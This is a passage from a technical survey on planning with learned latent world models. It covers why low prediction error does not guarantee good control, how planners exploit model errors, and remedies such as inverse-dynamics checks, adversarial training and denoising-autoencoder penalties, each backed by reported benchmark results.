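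A policy and a planner can work well together. The policy generates plans that resemble recorded behavior, and the planner uses the world model to choose among them. The model then only has to rank a few sensible plans correctly, which is easier than supporting a long search.

### Does lower prediction error mean better control?

Researchers often choose between world models by their prediction error on held-out data. You and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure for a planner. The error is an average over recorded states, but the planner uses the model on the states that its candidate actions would reach.

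Suppose first that the planner only considers situations that the data cover, but in different proportions. If no situation is more than $w$ times as common in the planner's search as in the data, then

$$\text{error in the search} \le w \times \text{error on the data},$$

where both errors are mean squares. A low error on the data then still offers some protection. But if the search reaches even a few situations that the data never contain, no finite $w$ exists. A model could be perfect on every recorded state and arbitrarily wrong about those.

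You and colleagues' bound on the damage, which the worked example mentioned, uses the gap in cost instead. Let $g$ be the largest difference between predicted and true cost for any candidate, $\hat A$ the plan the planner picks and $A^*$ the plan that is really best. Then

$$C_{\text{true}}(\hat A) \le C_{\text{pred}}(\hat A) + g \le C_{\text{pred}}(A^*) + g \le C_{\text{true}}(A^*) + 2g.$$

The outer steps use the definition of $g$, and the middle step holds because the planner picked the plan with the lowest predicted cost. None of the steps involves average prediction error.

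To test the argument, they trained models of the LeWorldModel type on TwoRoom and PushT, with two training methods and three random seeds for each. On PushT, three models had similar validation losses, between 0.0089 and 0.0103, but success rates of 78%, 84% and 92%. Across all runs, the rank correlation between validation loss and success was almost zero, at 0.024. Success had a correlation of 0.62 with how well predicted rollouts matched what really happened in the states the planner reached. In one training run, the checkpoint with the lowest loss succeeded 90% of the time, while the one from an epoch earlier succeeded 98% of the time.

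Both correlations are rough estimates because they come from about a dozen runs. Success rates are also noisy. Over 100 episodes, chance alone typically moves a rate of 85% by three or four percentage points. You and colleagues also report that choosing models by the better measure worked no better than choosing them by their success rate. The mathematical argument still holds, but it shows only that validation loss can mislead, and finding out how often it does requires experiments.

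*ATM* examines how a model can predict the next latent state accurately on average but fail to distinguish clearly between the effects of different actions, which leaves the planner little basis for choosing between them. Chen and colleagues measure this by training a small network to recover the action from the encoded states before and after a real step. On Cube, the network's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.81 with planning success, compared with 0.50 for prediction loss.

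They also trained world models to make actions easier to recover. Success on Cube rose from 74% to 84% when they applied this to real steps, but only to 78% when they applied it to predicted steps. The model receives the action as an input, so it can learn to predict states that contain a trace of the action not found in real states. A network trained to recover actions from predicted steps can then be very accurate on those steps and much worse on real ones.

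TwoRoom fits this explanation less well. There, training on real steps barely made actions easier to recover, yet success rose from 87% to 92%, and training on predicted steps did even better, at 94%. The measure still looks useful for choosing between models. A score based mainly on it picked the better of two Cube models 83% of the time, and 99% of the time when their success rates differed by more than five points. It takes a few seconds per model once the latent states are stored, while testing a planner in simulation takes minutes to hours. (The score has one adjustable weight, which Chen and colleagues fitted on models for the same task.)

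*RoboJEPA*, by contrast, found that models with lower rollout error on held-out data planned more successfully. Zholus and colleagues trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot, and the error fell predictably as training compute increased. In simulation, only the models with at least 2 billion parameters that had received the most training could solve tasks that involved handling objects.

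The results are compatible because the studies compare very different ranges of models. On PushT, You and colleagues compared models whose losses differed little, so other factors could easily have determined which planned best. The largest RoboJEPA model has over 300 times as many parameters as the smallest. Zholus and colleagues also measured error over whole rollouts, which is closer to what a planner uses than single-step error. Prediction error is therefore a reasonable way to rule out bad models but a poor way to choose between good ones.

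In another experiment that supports this, You and colleagues added a linear decoder that had to recover the measured state, such as positions, from each predicted latent state. This changes training only on recorded data, so in their theory it can't correct the model's predictions elsewhere. Success still rose by 7.8 percentage points on Cube, from a base of 65%, and by 1.2 points on Reacher, where the base model was already near its ceiling. Better predictions on familiar data help until success nears its ceiling.

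### An accurate model with a misleading score

A planner can also fail because its cost function is wrong for the task, even when the model is good. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang studied planners that look $H$ steps ahead but execute only the first $K$ before replanning. If the cost depends only on the state at step $H$, the planner evaluates each plan by a state it will never reach under that plan, because it replans first.

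Scoring the state at step $K$ instead restored performance on PushT and TwoRoom. Summing the cost over all steps, as PLDM does, largely restored performance on a broader set of standard tasks. These results make it more likely that procrastination caused the drop in success that Bansal and colleagues saw when CEM replanned after every model step. Someone who looked only at the success rate might have blamed the world model for that drop.

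Fixing the timing wasn't enough on Far Door, a deceptive version of TwoRoom. The agent may first have to move away from the goal to reach a distant door, so straight-line distance to the goal is a bad guide. The best planner that reduced each future to a single latent score succeeded in 26.5% of episodes. A method that set waypoints and used a local controller to reach them succeeded in 78.8% to 92.7%.

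Vesessook and Yang note that retrieving the nearest recorded example was also a strong competitor. The advantage may therefore come mostly from breaking the route into short pieces, rather than from how those pieces are chosen. Either way, a lower prediction error would not have solved the problem, because a planner that minimizes the wrong distance will choose poor actions even with a perfect model.

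### How errors compound over a rollout

Prediction error matters more over long horizons because each imagined step starts from the result of the previous one. If the dynamics are roughly linear, with matrix $M$, and each step adds a new error $\varepsilon_k$, the total error follows

$$e_{k+1} = M e_k + \varepsilon_k.$$

The effect of $M$ is easiest to see with a single number. Suppose every step adds an error of 1 and multiplies the existing error by $m$. After $H$ steps the total is $1 + m + m^2 + \dots + m^{H-1}$:

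| Multiplier $m$ | Error after 5 steps | Error after 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 25 |
| 1.2 | 7.4 | 472 |

All three models have the same one-step error. Their errors differ little after five steps but enormously after 25. With many dimensions, some matrices enlarge errors for several steps before shrinking them, an effect that You and colleagues analyze. These errors can ruin a short plan even when the system is stable in the long run.

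MPC encodes a new observation before each plan, which discards the error accumulated in the previous rollout. Error still accumulates within each plan, and Maes and colleagues list short planning horizons among the main limitations of LeWorldModel.

Training can also address the problem. In standard training, the model predicts each step from a real encoded state, so it isn't trained to continue from its own mistakes. Half of RoboJEPA's training loss comes from rollouts in which the model is given only the first few frames and continues from its own predictions. You et al. found that training on rollouts gave an average success rate of 91.3% on PushT, compared with 84.7% for one-step training. But one weak run accounts for much of that difference, and on TwoRoom the averages were within a percentage point of each other.

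### Training the decoder on imagined states

Decoders usually have the same gap in their training. They learn to decode states that the encoder produced from real observations, or at most predictions one step ahead. Later they may have to decode a state from hundreds of steps into a rollout. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*, add a loss for exactly that situation:

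$$L = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \| D(\hat z_{t+k}) - x_{t+k} \|^2.$$

The model rolls forward for $K$ steps, the decoder decodes every imagined state, and the loss compares the results with what actually happened. The PlaNet paper had considered this idea but judged that it took too much computation for images.

Shah and Shrestha tested the new loss on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of a chaotic system. They measured how long the decoded forecast's error stayed within half the system's normal variation. The new loss extended this from 3.87 to 6.97 time units without adding parameters, and improved the forecast in all ten configurations they tried.

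Part of the gain came from better dynamics, since the loss also trains the encoder and the latent dynamics. The rest came from a decoder that is less sensitive to errors in the latent state. When both models' imagined states were at a normalized distance of 0.3 from the true ones, the decoded error was 0.28 with the new loss and 0.38 without it. This helps forecasting but complicates monitoring, because the same latent drift now produces a smaller decoder error.

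Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, improved long forecasts in a different way. They trained the encoder to produce latent states that are easy to predict, and gave the decoder an earlier real frame to work from. Errors on long or unfamiliar robot videos fell by 15% to 24%. The predicted videos were also better for estimating how well robot policies would do in the real world, but this test did not cover planning.

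Shah and Shrestha tested planning on two classic balancing tasks. With a quarter of the usual data, the new loss raised the average return on a pendulum task by 13 points when both models received the same number of training updates. In some other comparisons, it did worse. An initial comparison had shown a gain of 1,072 points, but the smaller dataset had also meant fewer updates.

After full training, the new loss barely changed planning scores on the pendulum. Planning with the learned models scored about −177 with the new loss and −178 without it, while the same planner using the true equations scored −184 (higher is better). The model trained without the new loss was already accurate enough over the planning horizon, so forecasting further ahead made no practical difference on this task.

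## Why does a planner find plans that succeed only in the model?

A planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost. For any plan $A$, that prediction has two parts,

$$C_{\text{pred}}(A) = C_{\text{true}}(A) + \varepsilon(A),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the model's error about that plan. A low prediction can come from a good plan or from an error that happens to be negative, and the planner sees only the sum. Choosing the lowest sum therefore favors plans whose cost the model underestimates. This selection effect is the source of model exploitation, and even a fairly good model is subject to it.

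### The lowest of many estimates

Suppose that a planner compares 300 plans with the same true cost. The model's errors about them are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, so each prediction is right on average. But the lowest of 300 such predictions isn't. An approximation from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* puts the expected extreme of $n$ draws at

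$$(0.2069 \ln \ln n + 0.942)^4$$

standard deviations from the mean, which is about 2.9 for $n = 300$. The winning plan therefore looks about $2.9s$ better than it is. With 9,000 plans, as many as CEM draws in 30 rounds of 300, the figure rises only to $3.8s$.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the same thing happens to anyone who chooses the option with the best uncertain estimate. The chosen option should be expected to fall short of its estimate even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are all worth zero, and the expected shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations.

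When all the plans are equally good, the planner underestimates the cost of the plan it picks but loses nothing by picking it. But if one of the 300 plans is truly better than the rest by $2s$, it has the lowest predicted cost only about one time in five. The rest of the time, the planner picks a worse plan because the model's errors happen to favor it.

A real model's errors are correlated. An error shared by all the candidates does no harm, since it doesn't change their ranking. But similar plans pass through similar states, so if the model underestimates the cost of one plan, it probably underestimates the cost of its neighbors too. CEM samples each new round of candidates around the best plans from the previous round, so it can move further each time into a region where the model underestimates cost.

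The search also removes the real differences between candidates. Suppose that their true costs have a standard deviation of $\tau$ and are independent of the errors. Then, on average, the fraction of a predicted difference that is real is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}.$$

Early in the search, the candidates range from terrible to good, so $\tau$ is large and the predictions are a useful guide. Later, most of the candidates are about equally good. If the prediction errors haven't shrunk as much as $\tau$, the planner is mainly selecting for error.

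### More search, worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026) observed this in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* by executing a planner's current plan in a simulator after every round of search, rather than only at the end. They used DINO-WM on 148 problems from Wall, where an agent has to get through a door into another room, and LeWorldModel on 200 problems each from Cube and TwoRoom. The planner was CEM with LeWorldModel's usual settings and 30 rounds of search. The agent carried out each 25-action plan without replanning.

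On Wall, CEM's success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost, which Tian and colleagues computed from the image the agent actually ended up with, rose after round 11. Success fell only slightly on the other tasks, from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, although the search cut the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200 on all three tasks.

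They also executed 50 candidates from single rounds on Wall to measure how much of a predicted difference was real. On average, 85% of the difference was real at round 10, but only 44% was at round 20. In the formula above, that corresponds to $\tau$ falling from about $2.4s$ to $0.9s$.

To compare planners, they took the problems that a plan solved after at least one round and calculated the share that the final plan failed, which they call the adversarial rate. On Wall it was 64 of 122 problems, or 52%. They tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven had rates between 14% and 68%, and the other six at most 8%. The seven include both CEM and MPPI and all three world models, so the problem isn't limited to one system.

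The adversarial rate can make a modest decline look larger. On Cube, CEM solved 152 problems at some point in the search but only about 136 in its best single round. Some plans evidently switch between working and failing throughout the search, and any that are failing at the end count as lost. This switching can't explain the fall on Wall, where the success rate itself dropped by 17 points.

Gradient planners follow the same pattern. On AntMaze, Liu and colleagues reset the simulator to 720 saved states and executed plans after different numbers of gradient steps. The real distance to the target fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first 10 steps, then hardly moved, and stood at 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, and the gap between the two nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. The reason is visible in the gradient,

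$$-\nabla_A C_{\text{pred}} = -\nabla_A C_{\text{true}} - \nabla_A \varepsilon.$$

Each optimization step can raise a plan's predicted return partly by improving the plan and partly by shifting the model's error in the plan's favor. When the plan is hard to improve, most of the increase can come from the change in error.

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that the model's score stops predicting real outcomes after a long search has optimized actions for that score. At 300 saved states, they used the same frozen model to rank eight recorded action sequences, and then the results of eight separate gradient searches. Its ranking of the recorded sequences had a correlation of 0.41 with their real outcomes. For the search results, the correlation was −0.03, and the model's top choice was the best of the eight 12% of the time, the same as chance.

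This favors short searches that start from sensible plans. When Liu and colleagues started from plans proposed by a trained network, two gradient steps raised success on one AntMaze model from 84.0% to 94.7%, but after twenty steps it had fallen to 90.7%.

### The parallel with adversarial images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has optimized until a neural network gives a confident wrong answer. Tian and colleagues made one by adjusting a mosaic of colored blocks until an image classifier labeled it a tabby cat with a probability of 0.99. They argue that planning is the same kind of search. The actions correspond to the image, the goal to the label "cat", and the predicted cost to the classifier's score. Neither search requires the image to show a real cat or the plan to work outside the model.

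The parallel with adversarial images is imperfect. There is no attacker here, since the optimizer is a normal part of the agent. Tian and colleagues also call a plan "adversarial" whenever it reaches the goal in the model but misses it in reality. That includes plans that fail because of an ordinary gap or mistake in the training data, which better data would fix, whereas classifiers trained on correctly labeled photographs still have adversarial images.

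A more useful difference is that a plan, unlike a mosaic, has two parts that can be checked for consistency: the actions and the states that the model predicts they will lead to. The agent also finds out what the plan really does once it acts.

Tian and colleagues note that Boney and colleagues had reported the effect in 2019, using a model of physical states rather than images. The true return could fall during planning while the predicted return stayed high. Boney and colleagues addressed this with a penalty from a denoising autoencoder. Optimizing a policy against a learned reward model can fail in the same way.

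### Can anything flag a bad plan before the agent acts?

Perhaps the agent could detect these plans instead of avoiding them. Tian and colleagues took the problems that CEM had already solved and tested whether various scores could separate later plans that still worked from those that failed. This table gives each score's AUROC.

| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
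| Distance from the predicted end state to the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other OOD scores on the prediction | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Best score based on the planned actions | 0.63 | 0.56 |

These results are close to guessing. An OOD score measures how unusual a prediction is, but the planner has searched for a prediction that ends near the goal, and the goal is usually an ordinary situation. For all but one of the failing plans on Wall and 95% of those on Cube, the predicted end state was as close to the training data as a real image would be, even though the plan didn't produce that state.

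Once the agent has acted, it can compare its prediction with a real observation. In *Is the Future Compatible?*, Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) studied world action models, which generate a robot's actions together with the future they should lead to. They measured the latent prediction error over whole episodes. This error alone separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.77 for one model and 0.88 for another. These figures overstate how well the error works overall, because they cover only tasks in which successful episodes had the smaller error on average. In some other tasks, failed episodes had the smaller error, since a robot that has stalled is easy to predict.

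Ruan and colleagues also tried choosing between candidates before acting, by picking the one whose predicted future agreed best with the others. The success rate rose from 66.6% to 67.3% on one benchmark and from 90.2% to 93.0% on another. The tasks and models differ from those of Tian and colleagues, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they fit the view that a real observation adds information the prediction lacks.

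### A labeling error behind the worst case

Some of the failing plans used actions larger than any in the training data. Clipping every sampled action to the range of the data raised CEM's final success rate on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52 and lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 37%. On Cube, where only 3% of the actions were out of range before clipping, the adversarial rate stayed at 16% and success fell from 0.64 to 0.61. On TwoRoom, clipping almost eliminated lost problems, but success fell from 0.77 to 0.70. Clipping limits each action separately, so it can't rule out a sequence of ordinary actions that the model predicts badly.

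Tian and colleagues then traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the released dataset. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions, which the model also learns from, it moves only one. The model therefore predicts half the true change in position, and the planner chooses actions that are too large. The validation loss looked normal, presumably because the held-out data contained the same mistake.

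Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised the success rate from 0.39 to 0.82 and lowered the adversarial rate to 5%. Extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement, because on a set of 50 problems, the same fine-tuning reached a success rate of only 0.42 with the original labels, compared with 0.84 with the corrected ones.

So the most dramatic example of a planner finding plans that succeed only in the model came largely from mislabeled data on Wall. Four of the seven combinations with high adversarial rates are on Wall, so the overall count is weaker evidence about world models in general. But the other three, on Reacher and Cube, had rates of 47%, 17% and 16%, and Tian and colleagues report no labeling error there. The Wall result also shows that a consistent error can lead a planner to a failed plan even when validation doesn't reveal the error.

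### Reading the actions back

An inverse-dynamics model, like the small network in *ATM*, infers the action from two successive states. Seo, Kim and Kwak (2026), in *ACID*, use one to check whether a planned action matches the transition that the world model predicts for it. If $G$ is the inverse model, the mismatch over a plan is

$$r = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \| G(\hat z_{t+i}, \hat z_{t+i+1}) - a_{t+i} \|^2.$$

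The planner adds this mismatch to the predicted cost, so it searches for plans that reach the goal and keep the mismatch small. Seo and colleagues report that planning improved across four world models and six tasks, and that their method could match the usual planner's accuracy with much less computation. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) applies a similar check to world action models, comparing arm movements and gripper commands separately.

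Tian and colleagues point out that checking single actions can penalize correct plans. DINO-WM and LeWorldModel predict one state for every block of five actions, and many different blocks connect the same two states. Suppose an agent moves 3 units along a line during a block. It may have moved all 3 units in the first step, with actions (3, 0, 0, 0, 0), or 0.6 in each step. The states before and after the block are the same either way, so the best an inverse model can do is guess the average, 0.6 per step. A check on single actions then gives the first plan a penalty of 7.2 and the second a penalty of 0, although both are correct.

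In general, the penalty for a block of $k$ actions splits into two parts. With $\tilde a$ for the inferred actions and $S$ for the sum over the block,

$$\| \tilde a - a \|^2 = \frac{1}{k} \| S(\tilde a) - S(a) \|^2 + \| \tilde a^{\perp} - a^{\perp} \|^2,$$

where $\perp$ means that the block's average has been subtracted from each action. If the states reveal only the sum, the last term punishes good plans for their timing. On TwoRoom, an inverse model could recover the sum almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. For the single actions, its $R^2$ was −0.04.

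Their "round-trip check" therefore compares only the sums. The planner minimizes

$$C_{\text{pred}} + \lambda r,$$

and $\lambda$ adjusts in each round to the spread of the costs and mismatches among the candidates. Suppose that a failing plan has a predicted cost of 0.1 and a mismatch of 1.0, while a working plan has 0.3 and 0.2. Without the check, the planner takes the failing plan. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the totals are 0.6 and 0.4, and it takes the working one. The mismatch doesn't have to identify bad plans reliably. It only has to be larger for them by enough to outweigh the error in the predicted cost.

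On Wall, the check raised CEM's success from 0.39 to 0.76 without changing the world model or its labels. The inverse model took 4.5 minutes to train on Wall and added 0.2% to planning time. On Cube, it took 15 minutes to train and added 3.1%. The table gives results without replanning for all 13 combinations. JEPA-WM is the world model from the study by Terver and colleagues.

| Planner | Task and world model | Success alone | Success with check | Adversarial rate |
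|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI | Wall, DINO-WM | 0.24 | 0.55 | 68% |
| CEM | Wall, DINO-WM | 0.39 | 0.76 | 52% |
| CEM | Reacher, LeWorldModel | 0.37 | 0.41 | 47% |
| MPPI | Wall, JEPA-WM | 0.56 | 0.94 | 32% |
| MPPI | Cube, LeWorldModel | 0.62 | 0.72 | 17% |
| CEM | Cube, LeWorldModel | 0.64 | 0.79 | 16% |
| CEM | Wall, JEPA-WM | 0.71 | 0.75 | 14% |
| CEM | PushT, LeWorldModel | 0.82 | 0.81 | 8% |
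| CEM | TwoRoom, LeWorldModel | 0.77 | 0.81 | 7% |
| MPPI | TwoRoom, LeWorldModel | 0.86 | 0.80 | 7% |
| CEM | PushT, JEPA-WM | 0.67 | 0.52 | 6% |
| CEM | PushT, DINO-WM | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0% |
| CEM | PointMaze, DINO-WM | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0% |

The check improved success in all seven combinations with a high adversarial rate, and the gain was statistically significant in five. Success fell in five of the other six combinations, by as much as 15 points for JEPA-WM on PushT. The extra term seems to have mostly interfered with the search when the planner wasn't exploiting the model much.

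Whether the effects of actions add up also matters. They do when an agent moves around a plane, but the joint torques in Reacher have more complicated effects, and the gain there was only four points. In *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (2026), an inverse model that inferred actions from states ten steps apart did far worse than guessing the mean on Cube and PushT, so a check based on such a model would be mostly noise.

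Tian and colleagues recommend measuring the adversarial rate first and using the check only where the rate is high. They suggest that about 50 problems are enough to measure it. The measurement is easy in a simulator, which can return to the same starting state and execute the plan from every round. On a real robot it would be slow, and the failing plans could do damage.

The check beat several alternatives on Wall. Stopping CEM after its best round gave 0.56, and tripling the number of candidates gave 0.45. A penalty on disagreement among five versions of the predictor gave 0.61. Checking single actions, as *ACID* does, gave 0.64, though Tian and colleagues implemented this themselves, with their own inverse model.

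Even with the check in place, a planner can search too long. Success on Wall fell from 0.76 after 30 rounds to 0.65 after 60. The inverse model is also a learned network, and its mismatch is part of what the planner minimizes, so a long enough search can probably exploit it too.

### Retraining on what the planner proposes

Another remedy is to correct the model where the planner uses it. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, ran a gradient planner with DINO-WM, executed its plans in a simulator, and fine-tuned the model on what really happened. This is the alternation between acting and collecting new data that roboticists use against covariate shift. They compared it with a method that needs no simulator, which alters the recorded data to make prediction as hard as possible:

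$$\min_F \; \max_{\delta_z, \delta_a} \; \| F(z_t + \delta_z, a_t + \delta_a) - z_{t+1} \|^2.$$

For each recorded step, the inner part finds the small changes $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ to the state and action that most increase the model's error. The outer part trains the model to predict the recorded next state anyway. The table gives success rates in percent, with replanning. (Agrawal and colleagues didn't test retraining on the planner's plans on Reacher.)

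| Task | Gradient planner, original model | Retrained on its plans | Retrained on altered data | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |

Retraining on the planner's own plans helped on PointMaze but not on PushT or Wall, and it didn't shrink the gap between predicted and simulated cost. Agrawal and colleagues think gradient planners struggle because the predicted cost changes so irregularly with the actions that gradients lead into false minima. They conclude that missing data isn't the main problem. Their plots of the predicted cost on PushT show that training on altered data smoothed it, while retraining on plans did not.

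That explanation is plausible, but the evidence against collecting more data is weak. They fine-tuned for a single epoch. Each success rate also comes from 50 trials, so chance alone typically moves a rate of 80% by almost six points. A planner may also find new errors after each correction, so one pass may not be enough.

Agrawal and colleagues found that on PointMaze, CEM had almost no gap between predicted and simulated cost, unlike the gradient planner. This is consistent with Tian and colleagues, who found that CEM with DINO-WM lost none of its solved problems on that task. But the same planner and model lost half of their solved problems on Wall, so CEM's apparent robustness depends on the task.

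Training against exploitation is also possible without executing new plans. In *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) searched for actions close to a recorded action that the model predicted would come closer to the recorded outcome than the action that had produced it. They found such actions in all four environments they examined. When they executed these actions from the same starting state, the agent ended up farther from the recorded outcome. A planner with that outcome as its goal would have chosen the wrong action even though the right one was in the training data.

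Their training method takes one gradient step to find such an alternative, and penalizes the model if the alternatives have a lower average error than the recorded actions. With LeWorldModel, the success rate rose from 67% to 72% on Reacher and from 81% to 83% on PushT. The largest gain, from 82% to 96%, was on a stricter version of TwoRoom with a different base model. Wang and colleagues varied the planner's random seed but evaluated one trained checkpoint at a time, so the smaller gains could partly reflect luck in training. They also used the method to decide which actions to try next in the environment, which improved planning more than trying random nearby actions did.

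### What replanning fixes

An agent that replans sees where a bad plan has taken it. Overshooting is easy to correct, because the agent can walk back. On Wall, the standard test procedure stops each search after 10 rounds, before CEM's plans start to get worse. The first plan solved 54% of the problems, and a second plan brought the total to 88%.

On Cube, replanning raised CEM's success rate only from 0.64 to 0.70, while replanning with the round-trip check reached 0.81. Replanning doesn't correct the model's errors, so the next search can exploit them again. Some mistakes are also hard to undo, as when the arm dropped the cube far from its target in one of Tian and colleagues' examples.

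Replanning as often as possible doesn't help either. In *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning*, CEM's average success fell from 61.5% to 40.5% when the agent replanned after every block of actions instead of every five blocks. Bansal and colleagues saw a similar drop on PushT. Both drops probably occur partly because the planning objective ignores when the agent reaches the goal.

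Success rates with replanning can also hide exploitation. CEM's first plan on Wall solved 66% of the problems with the check and 54% without it, but after the second plan the totals were 89% and 88%. A benchmark that reports only the totals would show almost no difference, although the first plan is what matters when a failed attempt can break something.

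## Can reconstruction error keep a planner near its training data?

A world model is usually least reliable in situations missing from its training data, so one way to limit model exploitation is to penalize plans that visit them. Reconstruction error can serve as the penalty because computing it doesn't require a later observation. An autoencoder (an encoder and a decoder trained together to reproduce their input) processes an imagined state the same way as a real one. If it was trained on the same data as the world model, it should reproduce unfamiliar states badly, and the planner can penalize a plan for that error before the agent acts.

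*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that the ordinary planning cost, which is based only on the final latent state, doesn't keep the actions or the imagined states close to recorded ones, although some optimized plans stay close anyway. A reconstruction penalty moves plans back toward the data, but it can't show whether the planned actions would produce the imagined future.

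### A denoiser that points toward the data

Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, introduced this kind of penalty as a defense against model exploitation. Ideally, their planner would maximize

$$G + \alpha \sum_i \log p(u_i),$$

where $G$ is the predicted total reward, $u_i$ is a short stretch of predicted observations and planned actions, and $p(u_i)$ is the density of such stretches in the recorded data. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much familiarity counts.

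Estimating $p$ directly is difficult when the data have many dimensions. Boney and colleagues instead trained a denoising autoencoder $g$, which receives a recorded stretch with random noise added and learns to recover the original. Its best guess is the average of all the clean stretches that could have produced the noisy one, and this average lies toward the side where there are more data. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the exact relation is

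$$g(u) - u = \sigma^2 \, \nabla_u \log p_\sigma(u),$$

where $p_\sigma$ is the density of the data after adding the noise. So the denoiser's output minus its input points in the direction in which the data become denser fastest.

Suppose the data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 3, and the noise has variance 1. The noisy data then have variance 4. The best denoiser returns three quarters of its input, so it changes an input of 4 to 3, a difference of −1. The log density of the noisy data at $u$ is $-u^2/8$ plus a constant, and its derivative at $u = 4$ is also −1.

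The planner therefore maximizes

$$G - \alpha \sum_i \| g(u_i) - u_i \|^2.$$

If the planner treats $g(u_i)$ as fixed when it differentiates the penalty, each gradient step pushes the plan toward denser data. CEM can use the same formula without derivatives by subtracting the penalty from each candidate's score.

### A chemical reactor and a running cheetah

Boney and colleagues first tested the penalty on a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. They trained a recurrent network on about half a million steps of normal operation, then used it to plan how to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour. The planner made 10,000 gradient updates to a 30-hour schedule of valve settings, which the simulated plant carried out without replanning.

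Without the penalty, the planned valve settings jumped abruptly, the real process diverged from the model's predictions, and the pressure exceeded its limit of 3,000 kilopascals. With the penalty, production reached its target in about ten hours, faster than with a set of conventional controllers. This is a single demonstration, but it shows model exploitation in a system with few controls and plenty of data.

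The second test used Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged body with six joints that has to run as fast as possible. Boney and colleagues trained three world models for 300 episodes each and compared planners on them. The penalty raised CEM's average return from 10,955 to 12,967. A gradient planner failed completely without the penalty, driving the simulator into unstable states, but scored 12,796 with it.

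The evidence that the penalty rescues the gradient planner is more convincing than the evidence that it helps CEM. CEM gained about 2,000 points, but its returns varied by about 3,000 either way, and each average covers only three models and five episodes per model. On Cartpole, which has a single control, the planners weren't exploiting the model even without the penalty, and adding it made no noticeable difference.

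The quality of the density model also mattered. When Boney and colleagues replaced the denoiser with a simple Gaussian fitted to the recorded states and actions, the Gaussian helped in the first few episodes but then kept leading the planner to poor solutions.

### Penalizing imagined latent states

Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, brought the idea to a world model that predicts from images. Their system, WM-VAE, adds a variational autoencoder (VAE) to a model of the DINO-WM type. A VAE is an autoencoder that also learns to make its compressed codes follow a normal distribution. This one reconstructs latent states rather than images. With $V(z)$ for the reconstruction of $z$, the cost of a plan is

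$$C = \| \hat z_{t+H} - E(x_g) \|^2 + w \sum_{i=1}^{H} \| \hat z_{t+i} - V(\hat z_{t+i}) \|^2,$$

with both squared errors averaged over the entries of the latent state. The first term is the usual distance to the goal. The second charges the plan for every imagined state that the VAE reconstructs badly, including those it merely passes through.

CEM computes this cost for each candidate before it chooses the elites, so the penalty affects where the next round of samples comes from. A check on the finished plan could only accept or reject it.

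Jing and Boularias used small datasets of random actions so that the world model would have gaps. A simulated robot arm had to push a pile of particles into a target shape, push a rope, or pick up and place a cloth. They measured the result with the Chamfer distance, which matches each particle to the nearest one in the goal arrangement and vice versa. A lower distance means the result is closer to the goal.

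| Task | No penalty | $w = 0.125$ | $w = 0.25$ | $w = 0.375$ | $w = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granular | 0.391 | 0.422 | **0.362** | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | **1.014** | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | **5.372** | 8.246 | 6.109 |

The headline results, in bold, use the best weight for each task and show reductions of 7% for granular, 27% for rope and 42% for cloth. These results make the method look better than it is, because the weights were chosen on the same scenes used for the final score. Using one weight for all three tasks gives a fairer comparison. With a weight of 0.25, the penalty still helps on every task, but the reduction for rope shrinks to 18%.

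Each number is an average over only five scenes. The cloth results jump from 5.4 to 8.2 and back to 6.1 as the weight increases, which looks more like noise than an effect of the weight. The granular gain is small enough that it could also be noise. Still, 11 of the 12 results with a penalty beat the result without one, so the penalty probably helps, at least for a model with poor data coverage.

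The VAE in WM-VAE also receives only one predicted state at a time, with no information about the action that led to it. Unlike the VAE, the denoiser used by Boney and colleagues processes observations together with actions, so it can react to an unusual action in a familiar state.

### Using disagreement instead

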